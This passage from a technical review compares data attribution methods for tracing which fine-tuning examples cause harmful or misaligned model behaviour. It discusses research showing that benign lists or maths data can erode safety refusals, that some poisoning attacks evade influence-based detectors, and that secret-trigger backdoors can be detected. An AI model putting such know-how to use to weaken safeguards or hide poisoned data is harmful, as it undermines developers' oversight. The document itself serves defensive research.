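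To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini therefore had 3.2 million answers to score, compared with about 757,000 for the judge's ranking. If scoring an answer cost the same in both cases, finding the prompts cost over $2,000, far more than any of the three rankings. The probe is still cheaper than the gradient method, which used the same prompts. The judge didn't need them, so it is the cheapest of the three for this one behaviour.

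Storing vectors or gradients compares better with using an LLM judge as the number of behaviours grows. Once the vectors or gradients for all the pairs are on disk, comparing them with a new behaviour takes almost no time, whereas an LLM judge has to read the whole dataset again for each new rubric. A developer could probably also manage with far fewer than 8,000 candidates.

### Whether the gradient methods got a fair test

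Neither study compared a probe with the strongest gradient method available. The influence functions in *Concept Influence* had a curvature correction. From its description, the query seems to have been an average over evil answers with nothing subtracted. A persona vector is the difference between answers with the trait and answers without it, so some of the vector methods' advantage may come from this contrast rather than from the use of activations. Subtracting the average gradient of some acceptable answers from the query would have tested this with almost no extra computation.

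Xiao and Aranguri did the reverse, using contrastive gradient queries but no Hessian. Their Adam correction is only a partial substitute because it can't account for how parameters interact. The gradients also came from LoRA matrices trained on a twentieth of the data, so they only approximate those of the real training run. The probe and the gradient queries were both contrastive, and they performed about equally well. This fits the idea that contrast explains part of the gap in the other study, but it is only weak evidence because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

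A more basic worry about probes is that a text can match a direction strongly without teaching the model the corresponding behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for internal features that make a model misaligned when amplified. Amplifying one of them raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly the texts activated such features, which is essentially a vector filter. The top documents were full of villains and domination, but fine-tuning on them didn't reliably misalign the models, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the response or the phrasing of model-written text matters as well as the content. A projection measures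 what a text expresses, so a story about an evil tyrant may score highly without showing an assistant how to answer a question.

*STRIDE* (2026) describes a way to estimate the effect of training while keeping the speed of methods that read activations. It fits adjustments to a model's activations that imitate retraining on different subsets of the data, then infers each example's contribution from the subsets that contained it. The paper reports state-of-the-art accuracy for language-model pretraining. The method addresses an important weakness of activation-based attribution, but fitting the adjustments takes computation that a plain probe doesn't need.

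### Does the behaviour have to be known first?

A persona vector requires a trait that someone can describe. Xiao and Aranguri's version requires only a prompt that the model answers differently before and after training, even if nobody can name the change. In practice, they had to know that formatting instructions were the trigger to choose their 150 prompts, and they needed a judge that could recognise the harm. Gradient methods are no better in this respect, but an influence function can start from a single bad output that nobody understands yet. A vector from a single pair of answers would mostly reflect the quirks of those two texts.

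Some methods look for behaviours that nobody has specified. Xiao and Aranguri computed vectors for a few hundred random user prompts and a few hundred random training pairs, and clustered the table of cosines between them. Separate clusters showed the model learning to use bold headings, to give longer replies to greetings, and to comply with harmful requests. In OLMo 3, a cluster pointed to harmful role-play, and further tests showed that DPO had raised the rate of harmful answers to such prompts from 39% to 70%. A person still has to read the clusters and decide which are worrying. Goodfire also explains that the researchers first noticed the formatting trigger among the user prompts themselves, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would find it again. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a tiny model to misbehave on a secret trigger, then scored examples against internal features that appeared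 only after the fine-tuning. The scores separated examples with the trigger from clean ones with an AUPRC of up to 0.95, where chance was 0.5. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) uses gradients instead. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, rescaled their gradients with EK-FAC, and used sparse dictionary learning to express each one as a combination of a few out of 500 shared directions, or atoms. Only 43 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine between the gradients of an atom's top examples. These atoms mostly matched types of task and format, such as arithmetic, yes/no questions and bulleted lists. Even the "refusal" atoms turned out to be requests for missing input. Changing the model's parameters along the bulleted-list atom raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, so at least some atoms correspond to real behaviour.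 It is still unknown whether the method would pick out a harmful behaviour, because the dataset wasn't chosen to teach one.

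## Format, length and gradient size as sources of false matches

Most of the atoms that Rosser extracted from ordinary instruction data corresponded to a type of task or an answer format. Researchers disagree about which of the two a gradient mainly reflects. Xia and colleagues wrote that LESS goes "beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that teach the reasoning a task needs, but Kim and colleagues argue that it mostly finds examples with the same answer format as the target task. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle this, because each type of task usually has its own answer format. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice, so matching by format and matching by knowledge would pick similar examples.

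### The same questions in seven formats

In the experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues varied task and format separately. Their five benchmarks test general knowledge, reading comprehension, school maths, science, and predicting the output of code. The seven answer formats fall into three classes: true/false and yes/no; a choice of four options labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4; and JSON, a notation for structured data. Combining each benchmark with each format gave 35 datasets. They computed 64 gradients per dataset, leaving out the parameters that represent individual tokens so that shared answer words couldn't create a match through them. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosines over all 4,096 pairs of examples, with one example from each dataset.

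This average understates how similar two datasets are, because individual gradients are noisy, and some datasets are noisier than others. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues assume that each gradient in dataset $A$, scaled to length 1, mixes a direction $\mu_A$ common to the whole dataset with noise that is independent from one example to the next:

$$g = \sqrt{c_A}\,\mu_A + \sqrt{1-c_A}\;\text{noise}.$$

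The noise cancels in the average over many pairs, so the average cosine between two different examples in $A$ is $c_A$, and the average between an example in $A$ and one in $B$ is $\sqrt{c_A c_B}\,\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)$. Dividing this second average by $\sqrt{c_A c_B}$ gives the cosine between the common directions $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. For instance, if the average cosine is 0.04 within $A$, 0.09 within $B$ and 0.024 between them, the corrected value is $0.024/\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.09} = 0.024/0.06 = 0.4$.

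The figures given earlier are the corrected ones. They were about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same format class and about zero for the same benchmark in different classes. The second figure is no higher than the figure for datasets that share neither benchmark nor class, which averaged −0.001 and never exceeded 0.03. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten pretraining checkpoints each of OLMo and Pythia, and in OLMo after SFT and after DPO, so using a different checkpoint wouldn't avoid the problem.

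This is strong evidence about whole datasets but weaker evidence about single questions. At most 64 of the 4,096 pairs contain the same question twice, so the average would barely change if a question's gradient resembled only that of the same question in another format. A query about one specific fact could therefore still find relevant examples. Queries for a broad behaviour are more prone to false matches, because averaging the gradients of many harmful answers cancels what is particular to each answer and keeps what they share, including their format.

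Kim and colleagues acknowledge that all five benchmarks are question answering in English, that JSON is the only format in its class, and that they chose the classes themselves. They also measured only plain gradient cosines, without a contrastive query or curvature correction.

### What LESS selected

Kim and colleagues checked whether format affects LESS, a method that people use, by examining the data that Xia and colleagues published with it. For each of three target benchmarks, LESS selected 13,533 examples from a pool of about 270,000 that contained none of the benchmarks' own data. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles for which the model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. TydiQA consists of questions in several languages, with short phrases from a passage as answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two before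 it.

| Target | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation in the selection | Implied share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

In every case LESS favoured the target's own format. The factor for BBH depends on the definition of chain of thought, and falls to 1.7 if every example from the pool's chain-of-thought collection counts as chain of thought.

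Despite the MMLU figure, only about 3% of the selected examples had a letter as the answer. Long answers made up about 14% of the selection, a fifth of their share of the pool. Most of the rest must have been short or yes/no answers, since the selected answers averaged only 15 tokens. For MMLU, LESS seems to have selected examples more for having short answers than for having letters as answers.

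Xia and colleagues supported their interpretation with the example of a Bengali question about when Bengal was divided. Keyword search and a comparison of activations returned Bengali examples from unrelated tasks. LESS returned an English question about a passage on quantum computers, which they took as a sign that it had matched the type of reasoning. However, the answers to the two questions, "in 1905" and "1998", also match in form.

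Matching the format can help if the aim is a better benchmark score, because a model that has to answer with a letter benefits from practice at giving brief answers. Kim and colleagues say they dispute the interpretation of LESS, not its gains. When a developer is looking for the source of harmful answers, a benign list that ranks highly isn't always an error, though it looks like one.

### When lists and maths questions do the damage

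He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ran the search, mentioned earlier, for harmless fine-tuning data that weakens a model's safety training. They started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which refused all of their harmful test requests, and from Alpaca and Dolly, two public instruction datasets from which they had removed openly harmful examples. As anchors for the search they used ten requests for help with illegal activities, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. The score of a training example is

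$$g_z \cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g_z \cdot g_{\text{safe}},$$

where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are average gradients over the harmful and the safe answers. They scaled the gradients to length 1, because without this the ranking favoured short examples and made little sense to them. They also computed each gradient on only the first ten tokens of the answer, which usually reveal whether the model is refusing.

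They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time and sent it 520 harmful requests. For examples from Alpaca, the table gives the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer, averaged over five runs.

| 100 examples for fine-tuning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Highest-ranked, harmful and safe anchors | 66.5% |
| Lowest-ranked, harmful and safe anchors | 3.8% |
| Highest-ranked, harmful anchors only | 46.6% |
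| Lowest-ranked, harmful anchors only | 53.1% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| Random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. Selecting by activations instead of gradients gave 71%, the paper's headline figure, but did worse than gradients on Dolly (31.8% against 53.3%). On a set of school maths problems, the examples ranked lowest by activations did more damage than those ranked highest.

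Of the 100 examples that ranked highest by gradient, 45 asked for a list, and 32 were maths or unit conversions when the anchors came from hate speech instead of illegal activities. When He and colleagues put the answers to random examples into list form, the share of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5% (last row of the table). The questions were the same, so the format must have caused the rise. The method had therefore not just matched surface features and missed the harm, as the counts alone would suggest.

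They suggest that training on lists changes how the model begins its answers, so that it opens with "1. The first step is" instead of "I'm sorry". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports consistent results from fine-tuning the same model on two other harmless datasets. The first few tokens of the answer had by far the largest gradients, and ten training steps raised the success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 13.6% with one dataset and 22.1% with the other. But the change in openings can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary Alpaca answers don't open with an apology either, and they did much less damage than lists.

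The results also come from fine-tuning on 100 examples alone. A few hundred lists would probably matter less in a large, varied dataset. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca gave 34.6%, about half the figure for the top 100.

If many of the top-ranked examples are lists, a developer can't tell by reading them whether the method has failed. The developer can test this by rewriting the top-ranked answers as prose, training again, and checking whether the behaviour weakens. Rewriting changes only the format, whereas deleting the examples would remove the content too.

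### Length

Xia and colleagues offer a simple model of why short answers have longer gradients when the loss averages over tokens. The model treats each token's gradient as the sum of a part common to the whole answer and independent noise. If the common part has length 1 and each token's noise has length 10, the average over $T$ tokens has a typical length of $\sqrt{1 + 100/T}$, which is 3.3 for ten tokens and 1.4 for a hundred. The common part is the same in both, so the short answer's extra gradient length comes entirely from noise. When examples are ranked by plain dot products, this noise can put short answers near the top or the bottom.

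In this model, dividing by the gradient's length overcorrects. The cosine between an answer's gradient and its own common part is 0.30 for ten tokens and 0.71 for a hundred, so a long answer would score higher than a short one that teaches the same thing. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise in neighbouring tokens is independent, and the pattern in their data is more complicated. Randomly selected answers averaged 105 tokens. With dot products, the selected answers averaged between 11 and 20 tokens, depending on the target. With cosines, they averaged 15 for MMLU, 44 for TydiQA and 101 for BBH, which roughly follows the length of each target's own answers. Normalising seems to remove most of the general preference for short answers, and the rest looks like another case of matching format.

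*TRIM* (2025) reports that LESS still picks short answers for school maths problems, averaging 323 tokens. They are short compared with the answers picked by the paper's own method, and it isn't obvious which length is right for the task.

Gradient size becomes a bigger problem as the pool grows, because a large pool contains more outliers. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched for sentences that state a given fact. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK's score fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact to 0.001 with the full set of 19.6 million sentences. They think TRAK did poorly largely because it uses a different output measure in place of the loss and does not scale gradients to length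 1.

### Gradient size in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the size of a gradient can show where training took place but not what the model learned. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) demonstrates this with BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in models trained with GRPO. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT", using ten supervised examples and then 1,000 steps of GRPO. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses could earn a bonus reward for containing QZXBT. The task was to find the responses that had earned the bonus.

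These responses probably did cause the behaviour. In an earlier, very similar setup, retraining without them lowered the rate of QZXBT answers by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses did not change the rate.

The first three rows of the table show the share of top-ranked responses that had earned the bonus, in three training runs with identical settings. The control ranks responses by gradient norm alone, without a query.

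| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: cosine with the query | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Precision: norm only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Precision: chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| AUC within groups: cosine with the query | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| AUC within groups: norm only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Ranking by gradient norm alone matches the methods' precision of four times chance, which would look like success without this control. The norm does as well because GRPO rewards each response relative to its group, so a group in which every response earns the same reward has no gradient. The bonus created differences in reward within groups, so steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients. Among responses from early steps that had any gradient, 43% to 47% had earned the bonus, and no method did noticeably better than choosing from these at random. Nautiyal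 had recorded only one gradient per step, covering all its responses, so no method could have distinguished responses within the same step. Normalising didn't help, as dot products and cosines gave the same precision to three decimal places.

The last two rows come from a finer test with a separate gradient for each response. Nautiyal generated new groups of responses from a checkpoint at step 100 and tested whether each score ranked the responses with QZXBT above the others in their group. By then, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the word, so the model gave a low probability to responses without it. Ranking responses by their average log-probability did at least as well as any gradient method. The table shows the AUCs after he adjusted for this.

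Neither measure was reliable across runs. The norm worked in the first run, the cosine worked in the second, and both worked in the third. A new sample of responses from the second run's checkpoint lowered the cosine's AUC from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. Nautiyal concludes that nobody should trust an attribution result in reinforcement learning from a single run.

One result held in all three runs. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone, taken from the model's responses, matched a query that Nautiyal also built from real responses, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30. Its cosine with a query built by placing the word at the start of an artificial reply was near zero or negative. This supports scoring tokens separately, as IF-Guide does, and building queries from real examples of the behaviour.

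The experiment is small and artificial, with one model, one nonsense word and one training algorithm, and a text search for QZXBT would have found nearly all the responses. The exact link between gradient size and reward is specific to this form of GRPO, but other training methods may have similar problems. Standard GRPO, for instance, also gives longer responses smaller gradients, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains.

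### Whether contrast or curvature correction helps

A contrastive query should reduce format matches if the harmful and the acceptable answer have the same format. The closest to a measurement of this is He and colleagues' comparison of rankings with and without safe answers as anchors. With harmful anchors alone, the lowest-ranked examples did as much damage as the highest-ranked. When the safe answers were subtracted, the highest-ranked examples did more damage than the lowest-ranked. This is good evidence that contrast improves the ranking, because it comes from retraining, but it doesn't show that contrast removes format matches. The safe answers were refusals, which differ from harmful answers in format as well as content, and the selected examples still included many lists.

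Chang and colleagues found that the top matches for a query largely resembled the template of the question, even after a curvature correction estimated from the pretraining data, which should give less weight to formats that are common in that data. TrackStar therefore mixes in a second matrix, estimated from the queries, which shrinks whatever the queries have in common. This makes sense for facts, because every query has the same template but a different fact. But queries for an unwanted behaviour also have the behaviour in common, so the same step could shrink the part of the gradient that represents the behaviour. Estimating the second matrix from acceptable answers in the same format might avoid this, though nobody seems to have tried it.

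Neither technique corrects for the size of the training gradients, so normalising is still necessary. Nautiyal's finer test already used a contrastive query, made from two sentences that differed in one word, and its results still changed from run to run.

Nobody appears to have repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment with contrastive queries or EK-FAC. Doing so would directly test whether either one reduces format matching, and it needn't take much compute, since the original took about one GPU-hour for a model with seven billion parameters.

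### Checks before trusting a ranking

Until then, a developer can look for these faults in their own data:

- *Cross format with content.* Write a few harmful and a few harmless answers both as lists and as prose, and score all four kinds. If harmless lists score higher than harmful prose, the query mostly measures format. Comparing the share of each format near the top of the ranking with its share of the whole dataset, as Kim and colleagues did, is a quicker but rougher check.
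- *Match the random control.* When testing by removal and retraining, compare with random examples of the same format and length as the ones removed. Otherwise the benefit may come from having fewer lists, which any list filter could achieve.
- *Rank by norm and by length alone.* The attribution scores should do clearly better than both, as Paulo and colleagues' scores did against answer length. All of their training answers were advice of a similar kind, which leaves less room for format matches than a mixture of sources would.
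- *Run a keyword search.* *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) used BM25 to show how far one can get without access to the model, and it beat the gradient method there. For a contrastive query, the search should also be contrastive, and it should keep common words. Sindlinger and colleagues had to keep them because some of their sentence pairs differed in nothing else. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better at finding sentences that state a fact, but that one training step on TrackStar's choices had more effect on the model's answer. The keyword search therefore belongs in the retraining test as well as the detection test.
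- *Repeat the whole procedure.* Use several training runs and, where the query comes from sampled answers, several samples. An error margin from a single run doesn't include the variation that reversed Nautiyal's results.

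## How well the scores predict what retraining does

Deleting the highest-scoring examples makes sense only if the scores predict how the retrained model will behave. Researchers have tested this directly, mostly by training small models many times on different parts of a dataset. The predictions rest on four assumptions, and each of them fails to some extent for language models:

- *Training reached the only minimum of the loss.* A large network has many minima, and a short fine-tuning run, such as Paulo and colleagues' 369 steps, probably stops well before reaching one.
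- *The data change only slightly.* The influence formula describes a tiny change in one example's weight, but deleting the example removes all of its weight.
- *Effects add up.* The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores, which ignores any interaction between them.
- *The curvature approximation fits.* EK-FAC's simplifications made predictions less accurate even in the small networks that Hong and colleagues tested.

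GradCos leaves out curvature, so it doesn't need the fourth assumption. It replaces the first with the assumption that a single step from the final checkpoint is a good guide to the whole training run.

### Removing one copy and removing both

Suppose a parameter $w$ measures how strongly a model shows an unwanted behaviour, from 0 to 1. Two identical training examples each pull it towards 1 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and the rest of the data pull it weakly towards 0 with the loss $0.05w^2$. With $k$ copies in the data, the total loss is lowest at $w = k/(k+0.1)$, which is 0.952 with two copies, 0.909 with one and 0 with none.

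The influence function predicts the effect of removing a copy by dividing the size of that copy's gradient, 0.048, by the total curvature, 2.1. The table compares such predictions with the actual decrease in $w$.

| Examples removed | True fall | Influence function | Rescaled influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two copies | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| Both copies | 0.952 | 0.045 | 0.087 |
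| The only copy, in data with just one | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.909 |

Removing both copies has 22 times the effect of removing one, so no pair of fixed scores can predict both results by addition. The Shapley value would give each copy 0.476, which adds up to the right effect for removing both but is far too high for removing either one alone.

Rescaled influence functions, which Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed in 2025, correct the error for single examples. Deleting an example also removes the curvature it contributed, so the parameters move further than the standard formula predicts. Each of the two copies contributes 1 to the total curvature of 2.1, so the correction multiplies its score by 2.1/1.1. The corrected score is exact for deleting one copy because the loss is quadratic, but the prediction for deleting both is still wrong.

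The last row matters for data poisoning. When the model can learn something from only one example, that example supplies most of the curvature in its own direction and the model fits it closely, so its ordinary influence score is small. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe simple poisoning attacks that mislead detectors based on influence functions but that the rescaled scores still detect.

Interactions also affect the results of real retraining. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits models that predict the result of retraining from the whole subset of data used. In one task, one such model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual results. Reducing the same model to a sum of Shapley values lowered the correlation to 0.386, close to the 0.341 of a model with no interactions.

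### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test of attribution scores against retraining is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of the examples each.
2. Retrain on each subset with several random seeds, and average a measurement such as the log-probability of a harmful answer.
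3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results, then average it over queries.

A leave-$k$-out correlation does the same with subsets that each lack $k$ examples. Epifano's comparison used this method, removing groups of 685 examples.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained 12,000 image classifiers and 8,000 small GPT-2 models to test attribution scores against retraining. For GPT-2 models fine-tuned on random halves of a set of Wikipedia articles, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.464, so they explain only about a fifth of the variation in how the subsets rank.

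*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that EK-FAC consistently had a higher LDS than gradient similarity on CIFAR-10 images. This is better evidence for the curvature correction than the work on emergent misalignment, where EK-FAC and GradCos did about equally well. But the image classifiers were trained from scratch, so the advantage may not carry over to fine-tuning a language model.

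The LDS may also be a harder test than a developer needs. It compares models trained on random halves of a dataset, which resemble each other closely, while the top and bottom fifths of a ranking can differ a lot. So a modest LDS is compatible with the clear differences Paulo and colleagues found after removing one end of the ranking.

### How much of the error is training noise

Retraining on the same data with a new seed gives a different model, and this noise lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If $\rho$ is the correlation with the true average result for each subset, then averaging over $R$ seeds gives a measured correlation of

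$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues derived this for ordinary correlation and found that rank correlation behaves almost the same way. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for fine-tuned GPT-2, and 0.19 for a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. A perfect method would therefore score about 0.48 on CIFAR-10 with one seed per subset, and about 0.77 with five.

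Noise explains much less of the error on GPT-2. Dividing out its effect would raise EK-FAC's five-seed score only from 0.464 to about 0.48, so the rest of the error must come from the method and its assumptions.

Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. With this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score just as accurately, using a fifth to a half as many training runs.

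Noise is a much bigger problem when only one example is missing. If the effects of individual images add up, the variation between random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images is about 112 times the typical effect of a single image. The seed noise is 1.85 times that variation, or about 200 times the effect of one image. Estimating that effect with a standard error no larger than the effect would take over 80,000 training runs with the image and as many without it.

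### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation calculates how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every step of the actual training run, so it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

Take a single direction in the parameters, and suppose that the curvature $h$, the learning rate $\eta$ and the example's gradient $g$ stay constant. Extra weight on the example shifts the parameter by a further $\eta g$ at each step, while the rest of the data pull back a fraction $\eta h$ of the shift so far. After $T$ steps the size of the shift is

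$$r_T = g\,\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}.$$

After many steps, the shift along a direction approaches $g/h$, which is what the influence function uses. After only a few steps, it is close to $\eta T g$, which is proportional to the plain gradient used in the dot product. A real run can be near one limit in some directions and near the other in the rest. Over 369 steps, a direction with $\eta h = 0.1$ fully settles at $g/h$. A direction with $\eta h = 0.0001$ moves less than 4% of the way there, so an undamped influence function would overstate the shift by a factor of 28. Damping reduces this error, but only roughly.

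Exact unrolled differentiation takes a lot of computation for a neural network because the curvature keeps changing during training. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates it. Wang and colleagues explain that SOURCE splits the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. Vary and colleagues used three segments with two checkpoints in each in their tests. Unlike an influence function, an unrolled method can account for changes in the learning rate and for whether an example came early or late in training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* says that unrolled differentiation tends to predict retraining better than influence functions do.

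Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. Their method fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the result of training depends only on the weight of each example. It then works backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the query measurement with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one training step. Record how much the weight of each example in that batch affected the measurement through this step.
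3. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up the recorded effects for each example.

Saving every intermediate state of a long training run would take too much storage, so the algorithm saves a few and recomputes the others when it needs them. The gradient it computes is called a metagradient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data.

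The table puts MAGIC's results beside the EK-FAC result on GPT-2. The baseline is the better of EK-FAC and TRAK.

| Method | Model and data | Data removed | Target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 50% | average of five seeds | 0.46 |
| Baseline | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | one fixed seed | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | one fixed seed | 0.96 |
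| MAGIC | Gemma 2B with LoRA, instruction data | 1% | one fixed seed | 0.97 |

On Gemma, the baselines did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because EK-FAC and TRAK are meant to predict the average over training runs, while MAGIC predicts one particular run. But MAGIC also assumes a tiny change in weights and adds up the examples' separate effects, so its near-perfect correlations show that both assumptions are harmless when the removed 1% is random. The assumptions matter more as the removed share grows, and the correlation was noticeably lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20%.

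MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as a training run for each query. Running thousands of separate queries would take a lot of computation, but a developer can combine many harmful answers into one query. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for every filtered dataset, so a few extra runs would have been feasible. However, they removed the top 20% of the ranking, a much more selective change than the random removals in MAGIC's tests, so it is unclear whether MAGIC would predict the outcome well.

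The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the calculation starts is often enough to make them so. The scores then don't cover any data used in those steps. Fine-tuning already starts from a trained model, which may be why the method worked well on Gemma.

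### Predicting a distribution of models

MAGIC handles randomness in training by fixing the seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead treats the trained model as a random draw from a distribution, and studies how removing an example would change that distribution.

The average can hide a change in how much results vary between training runs. Suppose every run produces a model that gives harmful answers 20% of the time. Without a certain example, half of the runs produce a model with a rate of 0% and half produce one with a rate of 40%. Removing the example leaves the average at 20% but makes retraining much riskier. The paper shows a similar effect on a small regression problem, where removing one point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs. On handwritten digits, influence functions identified examples whose removal would make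 a measurement vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this.

The paper also argues that influence functions don't need a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. It proves that the unrolled calculation converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat, provided that training settles quickly enough into one of possibly many local minima and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. When the researchers trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing. This helps explain why influence functions can work for neural networks, but it offers little evidence about a model that stops after one pass through its fine-tuning data.

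Bayesian influence functions also replace the single trained model with a distribution, though only over parameters close to the final checkpoint. Starting from the finished model, the method takes many small training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the original parameters. Along the way it records the loss on each training example and on the query. With the sign convention used here, the score is the covariance of the two losses:

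$$\text{Score}(z,q) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\, L(q,\theta)\big).$$

If the loss on $z$ and the loss on the harmful output tend to rise and fall together, fitting $z$ better should also make the harmful output more likely. The covariance gives more weight to directions with low curvature because the parameters vary much more in those directions than in steep ones. To first order, it equals a damped influence function, but it doesn't require computing or inverting a Hessian.

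*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that on CIFAR-10 the Bayesian method had about the same LDS as EK-FAC, and a slightly higher one on the smallest datasets, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On a language model with 14 million parameters, EK-FAC did better, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling the parameters properly. On the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was around a hundred times faster, but that comparison covered only 400 training passages and 18 queries and did not include retraining to check the scores' accuracy.

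### When only the final model is available

MAGIC needs the whole training procedure and SOURCE needs checkpoints, so neither works for someone who has only a finished model and its training data. Wei and colleagues tested eight methods for this case. As their standard, they trained the finished model further with and without an example and compared the results.

Further training changes a model even when no example is left out, because the original training rarely reached a minimum. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effect of further training from each result, and averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. For each test example, they computed the cosine similarity between a method's scores for 50 or 100 training examples and the measured effects of leaving those examples out.

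The plain dot product and GradCos matched the effects best after a little further training, then less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never did as well as the dot product at its best. This is roughly what the formula for $r_T$ implies, since a short run stays close to the plain gradient. The dot product generally beat GradCos, presumably because a real training step depends on the length of the gradient, which GradCos ignores. GradCos did better in *DATE-LM*'s detection test, so the choice between them depends on whether the aim is to predict an effect or to find examples of a known kind.

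These results come mostly from small networks trained on tables of numbers. The match was much worse on images and film reviews, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may not approximate further training at all in those cases.

### Two negative studies and the replies to them

In 2021, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues in response that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". On this view, a low correlation can mean that the experimenters trained too few models to see the effect of one example. The CIFAR-10 calculation shows how serious that problem can be. Bae and colleagues had already argued that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function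 instead of retraining. Neither argument makes the scores a good guide to retraining, and noise doesn't explain EK-FAC's modest LDS on GPT-2.

In 2024, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* reported poor results in most of its tests. Li and colleagues attributed these to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that hadn't converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. MAGIC avoids the first two problems, and its result on Gemma suggests that they were serious. That result doesn't settle the third, because Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the loss on test questions, not what the model would write. Paulo and colleagues' experiments address it better, because removing high-scoring answers changed how often the model gave harmful advice.

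### Whether the methods agree with each other

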